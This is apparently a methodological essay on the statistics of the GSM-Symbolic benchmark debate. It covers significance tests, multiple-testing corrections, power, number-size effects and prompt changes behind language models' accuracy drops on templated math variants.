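The two models that fell off the list did so for different reasons. Gemma-2-2b should never have been on it, because the calculation of its standard error failed. The result was below 0.01, when every other model's was at least 0.27, and its confidence interval has no width. The software warned that it could not confirm it had found the best-fitting values. Długosz and colleagues tried five fitting routines, and all of them gave an odds ratio close to 0.73, so the estimate itself looks reliable. With a standard error like the other models', however, that ratio would be far from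 significant. The earlier version of the paper described this fit as a failure but still included the model among the ten.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a more borderline case. Its single fit worked normally, and its drop of 7.1 points is slightly larger than that of Mathstral-7B-v0.1, which stayed on the list while Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not. This difference in outcome is weak evidence that the two models differ.

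The same goes for the ten models that neither method picked out. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 dropped by 6.7 points, with a p-value of 0.067 and an odds ratio between 0.36 and 1.04. Those figures are compatible with no effect, and also with one as large as Gemma-2-9b's. "Eight of 20" is the number of models for which 100 templates were enough to rule out chance by the usual standard. The other 12 may include some real drops that the test was too weak to detect.

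Długosz and colleagues compared the two methods on 132 estimated effects from all their experiments, including those with other prompts and the model with number load. The methods gave different results about significance for 14 effects. Of these, 11 were significant only in the single fit and three only in the bootstrap, so the bootstrap was usually stricter when the results differed.

Five of the 11 came from fits with a convergence warning, like Gemma-2-2b's. In three of these, the single fit was significant but the bootstrap's p-value was around 0.7, which is no evidence of an effect. The nine disagreements without a warning are much milder, because they involve borderline results, with published p-values between 0.02 and 0.1, where almost any change of method could affect whether the result is significant.

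Bootstrapping takes far more computing than single fits, and some of its 2,000 fits fail. Under one of the other prompts, the number of usable estimates ranged from 1,844 to 2,000, depending on the language model. Długosz and colleagues still regard single fits as a reasonable alternative, since the methods agreed on 118 of the 132 effects. That seems fair as long as someone reads the warnings, because an undetected failure can look like an overwhelmingly strong result.

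### The Apple team's reply

Mirzadeh and colleagues answered their critics in two appendices to the published version of their paper. They wrote before the 2026 re-run, so they were replying to the coin-toss analysis, not the mixed model.

The first appendix describes the t-test and then the objection that originals and variants are two sets of data, each with its own sampling error. It calls the critics' preferred method a two-sample z-test. The critics used Fisher's test, but the two tests rarely lead to different conclusions with this many answers. The team wrote that statistical significance depends on assumptions about the data. Treating answers as coin tosses assumes that the questions are independent and equally hard for the model, which may not be true. The team accepted that its results would be "statistically non-significant" under its critics' assumptions, and said that extensive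 testing would add little to the paper's main point.

In the second appendix, the team explained why by describing a true reasoner, which gets either every renamed version of a question right or every version wrong. The team argued that coin tosses are the wrong model for such a solver, because it would get the same number of answers right in every set, with a standard deviation of zero. Gemma2-9b, by contrast, sometimes failed a renamed version of a question it had solved in the original. The team conceded that its ideal might seem extreme and left readers to decide which assumptions they prefer.

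The concession about statistical significance, if anything, went too far, because Ivanova and colleagues had found significant drops for three models, and for every model when the questions contained irrelevant clauses.

The complaint about coin tosses is reasonable, and the mixed model largely meets it by giving each template its own baseline instead of assuming that all questions are equally hard. Under this better method, 12 of the 20 models still fall short of significance. That leaves fewer significant results than the t-test, which gave near-certain results for almost every model, but more than the handful in the first re-analysis.

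The argument about ideal reasoners has a different weakness, which is that it supports the claim that models are inconsistent but not the claim that they do worse on the variants. Showing inconsistency doesn't require a significance test, because one renamed question that a model gets wrong after solving the original is enough to show that the model falls short of the ideal. But a model could be highly inconsistent and still be equally accurate on both sets of questions. The Apple team offered contamination as an explanation because models scored higher on the originals. To establish that explanation, the team has to show that the higher scores were not luck, which requires the significance testing it considered peripheral.

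The argument also covers only questions with new names. The team chose that case to exclude arithmetic mistakes, but the main variants change the numbers too, and even a solver that understands those problems perfectly can make arithmetic mistakes. In the team's tests, Gemma2-9b-it lost accuracy only when the numbers changed.

Finally, requiring zero variation is too strict a test to distinguish a careful solver from a pattern-matcher. If a pupil understood everything but made careless mistakes on 2% of questions, their scores would still vary from set to set with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, close to the 1.6 points for o1-mini in the 2024 study.

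## What the twenty models show together

Eight of the 20 models in the re-run had a significant drop when tested individually, but only Phi-2's remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. This is poor evidence that the other 19 models have no drop, because a test with 100 original questions will usually miss a drop of about five points. The 20 models together give stronger evidence of a real drop than almost any one model alone, though weaker than the fact that 19 of the 20 did worse suggests.

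### Correcting for twenty tests

When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level still gives a significant result one time in 20. Twenty such tests produce one false alarm on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%.

Długosz and colleagues therefore also applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm among all 20 tests below 5%. It puts the p-values in order, multiplies the smallest by 20, the next by 19, the next by 18, and so on. A corrected value can never be smaller than the one before it, so if a product comes out lower, the earlier value replaces it. These are the results for the eight models:

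| Model | p-value | Multiplied by | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | below 0.001 | 20 | below 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.013 | 19 | 0.250 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.024 | 18 | 0.432 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.025 | 17 | 0.432 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.026 | 16 | 0.432 |
| Gemma-2b | 0.030 | 15 | 0.443 |
| Mathstral-7B-v0.1 | 0.042 | 14 | 0.588 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0.043 | 13 | 0.588 |

Phi-2 passes easily, since none of its 2,000 bootstrap estimates showed a gain. No other model comes close to passing. Phi-3.5-mini would have needed a p-value below 0.05 / 19, or about 0.0026. But Phi-2 is also the model that often gave no answer under the standard prompt, so its drop is the hardest to interpret.

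The correction is strict because it limits the chance of even one false alarm. A common alternative, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. With that limit set at 5%, Phi-2 is again the only model to pass. At 10%, the first six models in the table pass, though the sixth barely does.

Whether eight or one is the better count depends on the purpose. The corrected figures are the better ones for claiming that a particular model's accuracy fell, and they support that claim only for Phi-2. Długosz and colleagues put the uncorrected count of eight in their abstract because they were mainly interested in how individual models fail. But they also concluded from it that the variant effect is "strikingly less prevalent a phenomenon than implied" by the Apple paper. Neither count supports that conclusion, because the number of significant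 results depends on how sensitive the test is as well as on how many models have a real drop.

### How large a drop the test can detect

The power of a test is its probability of giving a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%.

Take a model with 80% accuracy. By the coin-toss calculation, which treats the originals and variants as unrelated questions, the standard error of its drop is about √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. To be significant at the 5% level, an observed drop must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true drop has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, so the smallest drop that the test can reliably detect is

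(1.96 + 0.84) × 4 ≈ 11 points.

A true drop of 5 points would reach significance only about a quarter of the time. These figures use the normal approximation that Bowyer and colleagues warned against for small tests, so they are rough and may be optimistic.

Comparing questions from the same template reduces the standard error to roughly the standard deviation of a model's scores across the 50 sets of variants. In the re-run, that standard deviation was 2.4 to 3.0 points for the three models that scored closest to 80% on the variants. The smallest detectable drop therefore shrinks to 7 to 8.5 points, still more than the average drop of 5.3.

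The standard deviation across sets averages 3.0 points over the 20 models. If every model had a typical true drop of 5.3 points, the paired test would detect it about 40% of the time, so we would expect around eight significant results, which matches the observed count. That count is also compatible with large drops in some models and none in others.

Phi-3-medium shows how little a non-significant result can rule out. Its accuracy fell by 2.8 points, with a p-value of 0.30. Its odds ratio is 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 1.56. For a question that the model has a 90% chance of solving in its original form, this is what those odds ratios would mean:

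| Odds ratio | Chance of solving a variant |
|---|---|
| 0.13 (lower end of the interval) | 54% |
| 0.56 (estimate) | 83% |
| 1.56 (upper end of the interval) | 93% |

The interval includes both a small improvement and a very large decline. It also includes 0.23, the estimate for Phi-2, which was the only model whose effect remained significant after the correction. The data therefore cannot exclude an equally large effect, in odds, for Phi-3-medium.

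Even Gemma-7b, whose accuracy fell by 0.3 points, has an odds-ratio interval from 0.53 to 1.71. To show that a model has no meaningful drop, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest drop they would call negligible, then find an interval that excludes any larger drop. None of the 12 non-significant models would pass even a lenient version of this test, because all their intervals include a one-third cut in the odds of a correct answer.

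### Nineteen drops out of 20

If the variants made no difference, about half the models should have done better on them and half worse. Instead, 19 of 20 did worse. A sign test, which ignores the size of each change and counts only its direction, gives a two-sided p-value of

2 × (20 + 1) / 2<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.00004.

The 20 models are not independent observations, mainly because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If they were independent, this would be overwhelming evidence. Suppose the numbers in the original question about Sophie's toys happen to be easy to add. Every model then has a slightly better chance of getting that question right. If an unusually large share of the original questions happen to have easy numbers, all 20 models will tend to score too high on the originals, and the sign test will treat the effect of that one coincidence as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

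Many of the models are also closely related, and all 20 come from four developers. The average drop is 3.9 points for Google's models, 4.9 for Mistral's, 7.3 for Meta's and 8.0 for Microsoft's. All four averages are drops, but a sign test on four observations can't give a p-value below 0.125.

The size of the average drop is more informative than the count of directions, and it is possible to estimate how much shared luck would matter. Let ρ be the correlation between two models' luck on the originals. It is 0 if each model's luck is its own and 1 if all models are lucky on the same questions to the same degree. With a typical standard deviation of 3.0 points for one model, the standard error of the average over 20 models is

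3.0 × √[(1 + 19ρ) / 20].

The average drop across the twenty models is 5.3 points, and its standard error depends on ρ, the correlation between the models' measured drops. With ρ = 0 the standard error is 0.7 points, so the drop is nearly eight standard errors. With ρ = 0.3 the standard error is 1.7 points, and the drop is about three standard errors. The drop stops being significant at about ρ = 0.8, and with ρ = 1 the standard error reaches 3.0 points.

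A correlation that high looks unlikely, because luck alone would then make the models' drops differ by a standard deviation of only about 1.3 points. The actual standard deviation is 3.3 points even without Phi-2, so the models' true drops would have to differ a great deal. The correlation can be calculated from the re-run's individual answers, which show how far the models' scores rise and fall together across the 50 sets of variants. Until someone does this calculation, the average drop is fairly good evidence that something other than luck separates the two sets of questions, but not at the level of 0.00004.

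### Two tests on seven models

Ivanova and colleagues had already looked for a common trend in the 2024 scores. They thought it would be wrong to test all 25 models together, since so many were related, so they selected seven that they considered closer to independent. They took the largest and latest instruction-tuned model from each family, then repeated the test with the smallest. Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Mathstral and Llama-3-8B-Instruct are in both groups. The group of largest models also includes the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the group of smallest includes the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2, GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini.

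They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which partly accounts for the size of each change. It ranks the changes from smallest to largest, ignoring direction, then adds up the ranks of the models that went against the trend. Among the largest models, only Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better on the variants, by 0.6 points. That was the second-smallest change of the seven, so the sum is 2. If every change were equally likely to go either way, all 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 combinations of directions would be equally likely, and only three of them would give a sum of 2 or less. The one-sided p-value is therefore 3 / 128, or 0.023.

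The critique in ICLR Blogposts gives these results:

| Group | Two-sided p-value | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Largest models | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| Smallest models | 0.078 | 0.039 |

Ivanova and colleagues called this weak evidence of an overall decline, which is fair. The two results share four of their seven models, and both are sensitive to single answers. GPT-4o scored 95 on the originals and 94.9 on the variants. One more mistake on the originals would have turned that drop into a gain and raised the two-sided p-value for the largest models from 0.047 to 0.078. One more correct answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct would have lowered it to 0.016, the smallest value the test can give with seven models.

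The Wilcoxon test treats the seven changes as independent, but all seven depend on the same 100 original questions, and choosing less closely related models would not fix that either. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledged a related weakness, that each model's score on the originals comes from a single set of 100 questions and an inaccurate score could make the test's conclusion wrong.

### Were the 100 originals unusually easy?

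Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) provide a partial check on this. They also gave each model's score on the full GSM8K test and reported no significant difference from its score on the original questions.

Their table supports them. Across the 25 models, accuracy was on average only 0.6 points higher on the 100 originals than on the full test. Fourteen models did better on the originals and 11 did worse. The largest gap was 5.2 points, for Llama-3-8B. For the 20 models that Długosz and colleagues later retested, replacing the originals with the full test as the baseline reduces the average drop in 2024 from 5.9 to 5.1 points. So most of the drop remains when the baseline has 13 times as many questions. (Some rows of this table repeat another model's figures, but the average difference is small enough that this probably matters little.)

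This is reassuring, but the check does not separate two ways the 100 questions could be unusually easy. If they had easy storylines and needed few steps, their variants would be easy too, and the drop would be unaffected. The drop would be misleading if the particular names and numbers in the originals were easier than others that could have filled the same templates. The 100 templates could be slightly harder than average while their original numbers were slightly easier, and scores on the 100 questions would still match scores on the full test.

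The check also cannot distinguish contamination from a difference in difficulty. The whole GSM8K test set is public, so a model that had seen it in training would have an advantage on all 1,319 questions, including the 100 originals. People wrote all of those questions, while a program filled in the numbers in the variants. If the program tended to choose larger numbers, the variants would be harder than both the originals and the full test.

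### One regression for all the models

A better way to combine the evidence would be to put every model's answers into a single mixed model. In the same notation as before, it could be

Correct ~ Variant + (1 + Variant | Id) + (1 + Variant | Model).

The term for "Id" gives each template its own difficulty and its own variant effect. The term for "Model" does the same for each language model. The coefficient of "Variant" is the average effect across templates and models. Its standard error reflects the use of only 100 templates and 20 models, however many answers they produce. A fuller version would add a term for model families.

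The regression must let the effect differ by template because each template has only one original question. If that question is unusually easy, the template's variant effect will look unusually large for every model. Without a term for this, the regression would count the 20 models' answers to that question as 20 separate pieces of evidence, which is the same mistake as in the sign test.

Długosz and colleagues have the 102,000 answers needed for a combined analysis but fitted each language model separately. The closest published analysis is in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, where Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) tested newer open-weight models. They corrected the GSM-Symbolic templates, translated them to cover 15 languages including English, and generated 20 variants of each question. Accuracy was 3.1 points lower on the variants on average. Their regression combined all the models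 and languages and gave an odds ratio of 0.74 (−0.30 on the log-odds scale, p < 10<sup>−15</sup>). The median odds ratio among the 20 older models is 0.57.

The odds ratio is a useful estimate, but the p-value is far too small. In the regression, each template has its own difficulty, and the variant effect can differ between languages but not between templates or models. Dozens of models answering translations of the same 100 originals therefore count as largely independent evidence about the effect. Enevoldsen and colleagues avoided this problem for languages by not treating models tested in the same language as independent observations of that language. The same reasoning applies to templates. In English alone, the drop was 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 4.0. That interval includes both no drop and a drop close to the average for the older models.

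More variants per template would barely improve precision. Enevoldsen and colleagues calculated that going from 10 to 20 variants per template reduces the standard error of a model's accuracy by only 3%, and that no number of further variants could reduce it by more than another 3.4%. Halving it would take about 400 templates instead of 100. The same increase would halve the standard error of the drop, since each new template adds another original question. If someone wrote templates for all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, the smallest drop that a paired test could reliably detect in a model with about 80% accuracy would fall from 7–8.5 points to about 2.

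## Checking whether the variants are harder questions

The 20 models' lower average on the variants is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be due to number size. The variants contain larger numbers than the originals, which would make the arithmetic harder even for a model that had never seen the originals. For the eight models with significant drops in the re-run, correcting for number size removes a little under a fifth of the variant effect on average, though it removes about half for one model.

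### The ranges in the toy template

In Sophie's question, the total is 62 toys and the answer is 14 bouncy balls. The template made from it uses totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200, so every variant has a larger total and a larger answer than the original.

Ivanova and colleagues pointed this out in the critique in ICLR Blogposts. They proposed ranges that include the original values, such as 10 to 100 for the total and 4 to 40 for the balls, and estimated how much the smaller numbers would help. They treated the question as three additions and used the curves they had fitted to two models' accuracy on plain sums. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance of getting all three right is

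Apple's ranges: 0.949 × 0.941 × 0.920 ≈ 82.1%

Proposed ranges: 0.955 × 0.954 × 0.950 ≈ 86.6%.

The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's 5.9-point drop in 2024. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the smaller ranges raise the chance by only 0.8 points, from 98.2% to 99.0%. That model dropped by 7.1 points in the re-run, so this kind of arithmetic would explain little of its drop.

The figures for Phi-3.5-mini probably overstate its arithmetic errors. If they were right, the model would get at least one of three small additions wrong 13% of the time, even with every step set up correctly. Yet it answered 88% of the original questions correctly in 2024, and GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, many of them harder than addition. To score that well with such unreliable arithmetic, it would have had to make almost no other kind of mistake. The estimate also covers a single template, and Ivanova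 and colleagues claimed only that arithmetic could explain part of the drop if other templates have the same problem.

### The Apple team's defence

Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered the objection. They widened the ranges of numbers slightly because they needed many variants of each question and the templates' conditions rule out many combinations. In an appendix, they argued that this did not make the arithmetic too hard for the models.

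They first counted the digits in final answers and intermediate results. The variants have fewer one-digit and two-digit answers than the GSM8K test set and more three-digit ones, but most answers have fewer than five digits. They then asked Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium questions such as "What is x plus y?", with at least 1,000 test cases for each operation and number of digits. Both models added and subtracted almost perfectly up to four digits and were very accurate at multiplication and division.

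A more realistic check tested the arithmetic in Gemma2-9b-it's responses. The team extracted each equation the model had written and compared its two sides. On GSM8K, 98.9% of the equations were correct, and on the variants 98.3% were. For three-digit calculations, accuracy fell from 99.3% on GSM8K to 97.6% on the variants.

A difference of 0.6 points per equation looks negligible, but one wrong equation usually spoils the final answer, and most solutions contain several. For a solution with four equations, the chance that all are correct falls from 0.989<sup>4</sup> ≈ 95.7% to 0.983<sup>4</sup> ≈ 93.4%, a drop of 2.3 points. Gemma2-9b-it's whole drop was 7.9 points in 2024 and 3.4 in the re-run. Arithmetic could therefore account for somewhere between a third and two thirds of it. (The calculation is rough, because errors may cluster in the same few solutions and a model that has misunderstood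 a problem may also write false equations.)

According to the appendix, arithmetic is unlikely to explain the much larger drop on the longest questions, which have two added clauses. This is reasonable because the answers to those questions have about as many digits as the answers to the ordinary variants. But it does not settle whether the ordinary variants are harder than the originals.

### Larger integers in the question texts

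Długosz and colleagues extracted every integer written in digits in the two sets of questions and compared them with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For each possible value, the test compares the share of integers at or below that value in each set. The largest gap was 12 percentage points (a test statistic of 0.12, with a p-value below 0.001), with the originals having the larger share. The p-value, unlike the gap, depends on the assumption that the integers are independent, which they are not, because each original shares a template with 50 variants.

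The team presented this as contradicting the Apple paper's statement that the range of numbers "does not increase significantly". But the two teams measured different things. The Apple team counted digits in the results of calculations and compared the variants with the full GSM8K test, while the 2026 team looked at the size of the numbers in the questions and compared the variants with the 100 originals. Changing 31 blocks to 71, for example, makes a number in the question larger without adding a digit. The Apple team's own counts also show a shift towards results with more digits, so the two analyses agree on the direction. Neither analysis can show whether the shift is large enough to affect the models' accuracy.

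### Measuring a question's number load

To relate number size to accuracy, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a number load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the integers in its text. They left out fractions and numbers written as words, such as "three" or "twice". Making one number ten times larger adds one to the load.

For Sophie's question, which contains the numbers 31, 8, 9 and 62, the load is

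1.491 + 0.903 + 0.954 + 1.792 = 5.14.

For the variant about Valeria, with 71, 47, 30 and 238, it is

1.851 + 1.672 + 1.477 + 2.377 ≈ 7.38.

The variant's load is 2.24 units higher. For Phi-2, each extra unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.76, so switching from Sophie's numbers to Valeria's multiplies the odds by 0.76<sup>2.24</sup> ≈ 0.54. If Phi-2 had a 60% chance of answering correctly with Sophie's numbers, it would have a 45% chance with Valeria's.

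### Adding number load to the mixed model

The figure of 0.76 comes from a second mixed model, which adds number load to the basic one:

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b* × Variant + *c* × Load + *u*.

As before, *b* is the variant effect and *u* is the template's difficulty. The new coefficient *c* is the effect of one unit of number load, and *e*<sup>*c*</sup> is its odds ratio. The regression can separate *b* from *c* because the 50 variants of a template have different loads. If a model does worse on variants with larger numbers, *c* is negative. The regression uses *c* to estimate how much of the drop comes from the variants' larger numbers, and *b* is the remainder.

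Długosz and colleagues published this analysis for the eight models with significant drops. The table gives their odds ratios, which are bootstrap medians and so differ slightly from those of the single fits. The last column, calculated from these odds ratios, gives the share of the variant effect, on the log-odds scale, that disappears after the correction. A minus sign means the effect grew.

| Model | Variant effect before | Effect of one unit of load | Variant effect after | p-value after | Share removed |
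|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.31 | below 0.001 | 20% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.239 | 52% |
| Gemma-2b | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.081 | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.43 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.013 | −9% |
| Mathstral-7B-v0.1 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.046 | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.49 | 1.09 | 0.45 | 0.013 | −12% |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.133 | 21% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.207 | 40% |

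The variant effect is no longer significant for Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-2b, Gemma-7b-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. In the abstract, the team describes this as number size accounting "for significance in half of the remaining cases", which is accurate but easy to misread as number size explaining half of the drops.

For Gemma-7b-it and Gemma-2b, it explains only about a fifth of the effect. Gemma-7b-it's p-value was 0.043 before the correction, so a small change pushed it over 0.05. Its odds ratio moved only from 0.50 to 0.58, and Gemma-2b's moved from 0.42 to 0.49. With single fits instead of the bootstrap, Gemma-2b's effect stays significant and Mathstral's does not, so the count is still four but the set of models changes.

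Number size matters much more for Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, whose variant effects shrink by 52% and 40% after accounting for it. Phi-2 is about as sensitive to large numbers as these two, but its drop is so large that most of it remains. For Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3-8B, larger numbers have no measurable effect.

Sophie's question is probably an extreme case. For most of the eight models, the change in the variant effect is about what one extra unit of load would produce, so a typical variant's load seems to be about one unit higher than its original's, rather than 2.24 units higher as in Sophie's question. One extra unit would lower Phi-2's chance of answering correctly from 60% to 53%.

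All eight odds ratios stay below 1 after the correction. However, the team chose these models for their significant drops, which weakens the evidence because drops selected that way tend to reflect bad luck as well as a real effect. Running the same regression on the other 12 models, using answers the re-run already has, would show how much of the average 5.3-point drop remains after the correction.

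Number load is also a crude measure of difficulty. 30 × 40 and 37 × 43 have loads of 3.08 and 3.20, although the second is much harder to work out. Długosz and colleagues acknowledged that the measure leaves out fractions, decimals, carrying and the way each model splits numbers into tokens. Controlling for a crude measure usually removes too little of the arithmetic effect, and the rest stays in *b*. The true share due to harder arithmetic could therefore be well above a fifth.

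### Names, numbers and contamination

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that new numbers lowered accuracy more than new names did. Number size could explain this, because new names leave the arithmetic unchanged, but so could contamination. If a model has memorised the answer to Sophie's question, 14 bouncy balls, that answer is still right when only the name changes to Valeria, but wrong once the numbers change.

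The scores for changing both numbers and names are more informative. Gemma2-9b-it scored 4 points lower with both changed than with new numbers alone. If the numbers came from the same ranges both times, arithmetic can't explain the difference. Chance in which variants the program generated can't explain it either, because each average has a standard error of only about 0.4 points. Familiar names might have helped the model recall the steps of the original solution, but then new names alone should have lowered its accuracy a little, and instead it rose by 1.6 points. Llama3-8b-instruct's scores hardly changed in any of these tests, so this is at best a hint of contamination in one model.

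A better test would keep the names and replace the numbers with others of about the same size. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with a question set called GSM-Ranges. They chose 100 GSM8K questions with one-digit and two-digit numbers and no division, and generated 50 variations of each at six levels. At level 1, each new number has as many digits as the old one. At level 2, the new numbers lie between 100 and 1,000, and the range rises tenfold with each level, reaching 1 million to 10 million at level 6. In multiplications, only one of the two numbers grows.

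The team also separated logical errors from slips in arithmetic or in copying a number. GPT-4o translated the reasoning behind each wrong answer into a Python program without correcting the logic. If the program gave the right answer, the model had set up the problem correctly and then made a slip. Otherwise, the error was logical. In a manual check of 200 responses, this method classified 197 correctly.

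The table gives the percentage of responses with logical errors, followed by the percentage with slips:

| Model | Originals | Same digits (level 1) | 100 to 1,000 (level 2) | 1 to 10 million (level 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 / 3 | 24.3 / 3.6 | 30.9 / 14.7 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 29 / 12 | 33.3 / 9.3 | 37.5 / 25.1 | 43.3 / 42.0 |
| Mathstral 7B v0.1 | 7 / 2 | 9.0 / 2.0 | 11.6 / 10.1 | 14.8 / 27.6 |
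| WizardMath 7B v1.1 | 7 / 2 | 8.1 / 4.1 | 14.0 / 15.5 | 19.1 / 42.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 / 2 | 14.5 / 1.9 | 17.0 / 25.1 | 19.4 / 68.8 |
| Phi-3 Mini 4K | 10 / 1 | 7.7 / 0.5 | 9.1 / 6.2 | 12.2 / 28.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 / 0 | 5.0 / 0.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 | 9.9 / 16.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11 / 0 | 13.5 / 0.5 | 15.0 / 5.1 | 17.3 / 38.6 |
| GPT-4o | 4 / 0 | 5.1 / 0.1 | 6.9 / 0.8 | 5.3 / 5.2 |

With new numbers of the same length, total errors rose by only 1.5 points on average. Gemma 2 2B's errors rose by 6.9 points, while Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.2 3B made fewer errors than on the originals. Shrestha and colleagues saw the gaps as a possible sign of contamination in some models. The gaps could also be due to chance, since each model's score on the originals again comes from only 100 questions. From level 1 to level 2, errors rose by another 12.6 points on average. The numbers in GSM-Symbolic grew much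 less than they did between these levels, so the 12.6-point rise does not apply to it, but the comparison suggests that larger numbers can hurt these models' accuracy far more than new numbers of the same length.

### Larger numbers and faulty logic

About three quarters of the extra errors at level 2 were slips. The rest were logical errors, even though the reasoning the questions required had not changed. From level 1 to level 6, the rate of logical errors rose by 14 points for Gemma 2 2B, 10 for Mistral 7B and only 0.2 for GPT-4o.

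In one level 6 question, a friend gives Laurel 8,852,986 baby outfits, she receives twice as many at a party, and her mother adds 5,309,889. One model correctly doubled the first number and added the mother's outfits, but left out the friend's. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that such numbers are rare in training data. Another possibility is that long numbers make a problem harder to keep track of, as they might for a person. The questions also become absurd at this scale, which may confuse a model.

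The models could usually still find the correct approach. The team had four of them answer each of 100 questions up to 48 times, with some randomness in the choice of words. Gemma 2 2B's first attempt had the right logic on 74 questions at level 1 and 59 at level 6. Over 48 attempts, it used the right logic at least once on 92 questions at level 1 and 94 at level 6. Some of those successes may be lucky guesses, but large numbers seem to make sound reasoning less frequent without ruling it out. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model built to reason at length before answering, made between 4 and 8 errors per 100 questions at every level, and wrote twice as much at level 6 as at level 1.

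These results complicate the number-load correction, because *c* includes every kind of mistake that larger numbers cause, not just arithmetic errors. For the eight models in the re-run, most of *c* does seem to come from arithmetic errors, since number load had no significant effect on any of them when they wrote Python code to do the calculation.

Shrestha and colleagues also tested whether arithmetic is harder inside a word problem. They gave each model the calculations it had got wrong at levels 1 and 2 again, this time without the word problem. Mistral 7B repeated its mistake on only 274 of 1,313 level 2 calculations. But models will almost always do better on a second attempt at calculations chosen because they went wrong. A fair test would also repeat the calculations that went right the first time and count the new mistakes. If arithmetic is harder inside a word problem, Mirzadeh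 and colleagues' questions of the form "What is x plus y?" make models' arithmetic look more reliable than it is in practice.

### Whether arithmetic slips are failures of reasoning

Ivanova and colleagues divide solving a word problem into two steps: turning the text into a sequence of operations, and carrying them out. They argue that only the first step requires reasoning, and Długosz and colleagues agree. Mirzadeh and colleagues largely accept this distinction, since they set out to test logic and left arithmetic out of their description of an ideal reasoner. They therefore disagree with the other two groups mainly about how many of the errors are arithmetic.

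The Apple paper's own discussion of reasoning gives a reason to count the slips, because it includes applying known steps to longer inputs. For example, someone who could add two-digit numbers but not three-digit ones would not have understood addition. But occasional slips are poor evidence of such a failure to understand, because people who understand addition make them too.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested calculation and problem set-up separately in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models. For a question about what Weng earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour, they tested calculation by asking for the value of 12 × (50/60), and set-up by replacing the numbers with *x* and *y* and asking for an expression. Without written steps, the models made more errors in calculation than in set-up. The team suggested that drops like the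 one on GSM-Symbolic may therefore come mainly from arithmetic.

That inference goes too far, because GSM-Symbolic's standard prompt asks for written steps, which largely fix the weakness Cheng and colleagues found. In their own tests, writing out the steps raised accuracy on calculation by 59 points on average, but on setting up a problem in symbols by only 7.

Regrading the re-run's responses could test this more directly. *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022) describes a grading method in which a calculator recomputes each equation in a model's working and carries the corrected result forward. If a model writes 5 + 5 = 11 and then 11 × 2 = 22, the calculator changes the first result to 10 and the final answer to 20. Applying this method to both the originals and the variants would remove most arithmetic slips from the comparison without changing the prompt. Any remaining drop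 in accuracy would have to come from something other than arithmetic errors, though larger numbers could still be the cause if they led a model to set up the problem wrongly.

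## Changing the prompt to see whether the drop survives

Długosz and colleagues retested the eight models with significant drops on all the questions, using four new prompts. The average drop shrank from 9.2 points to between 3 and 4 under two prompts that changed how the solutions were written, and it nearly disappeared under two that asked for Python code. Five of the eight models had no significant drop under any of the new prompts. But choosing only models with significant drops would have produced some of this shrinkage anyway, and under the prompts without code, much of it came from lower scores on the original questions. The results are informative about Phi-2, whose drop depends on whether the model or Python does the arithmetic, but much less so about most of the other models.

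### Four ways of writing a solution

All four prompts keep the standard prompt's eight example questions but change their solutions and the instruction at the top. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The task is to find how many are left. The standard prompt gives the solution in ordinary sentences after "Let's think step by step". The solutions below are slightly shortened.

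The reworded prompt drops that phrase and announces each calculation before doing it:

```
First, add up the chocolates:
32 + 42 = 74
Next, take away the eaten ones:
74 - 35 = 39
The final answer is 39.
```

Changing the prompt tests whether the drop depends on the exact wording of the standard prompt, which researchers have used so often that models may have learnt it. This is a weak test for contamination, though, because the test questions stay the same. A model that has memorised the question about Sophie's toys still receives it word for word. New example solutions in the prompt could interfere only indirectly, by steering the model away from the solution it memorised.

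The headings prompt makes the model list what it knows before it calculates:

```
Given:
Leah's chocolates: 32
Her sister's chocolates: 42
Chocolates eaten: 35
To find: chocolates left
Solution:
32 + 42 = 74
74 - 35 = 39
The final answer is 39.
```

This tests what the team calls variable binding, or keeping track of which number belongs to which object. If a model tends to mix up the numbers, a written list should help. The team also expected that a strict format might distract some models.

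The code prompt asks for a Python function:

```
def solution():
    leah = 32
    sister = 42
    eaten = 35
    total = leah + sister
    return total - eaten
```
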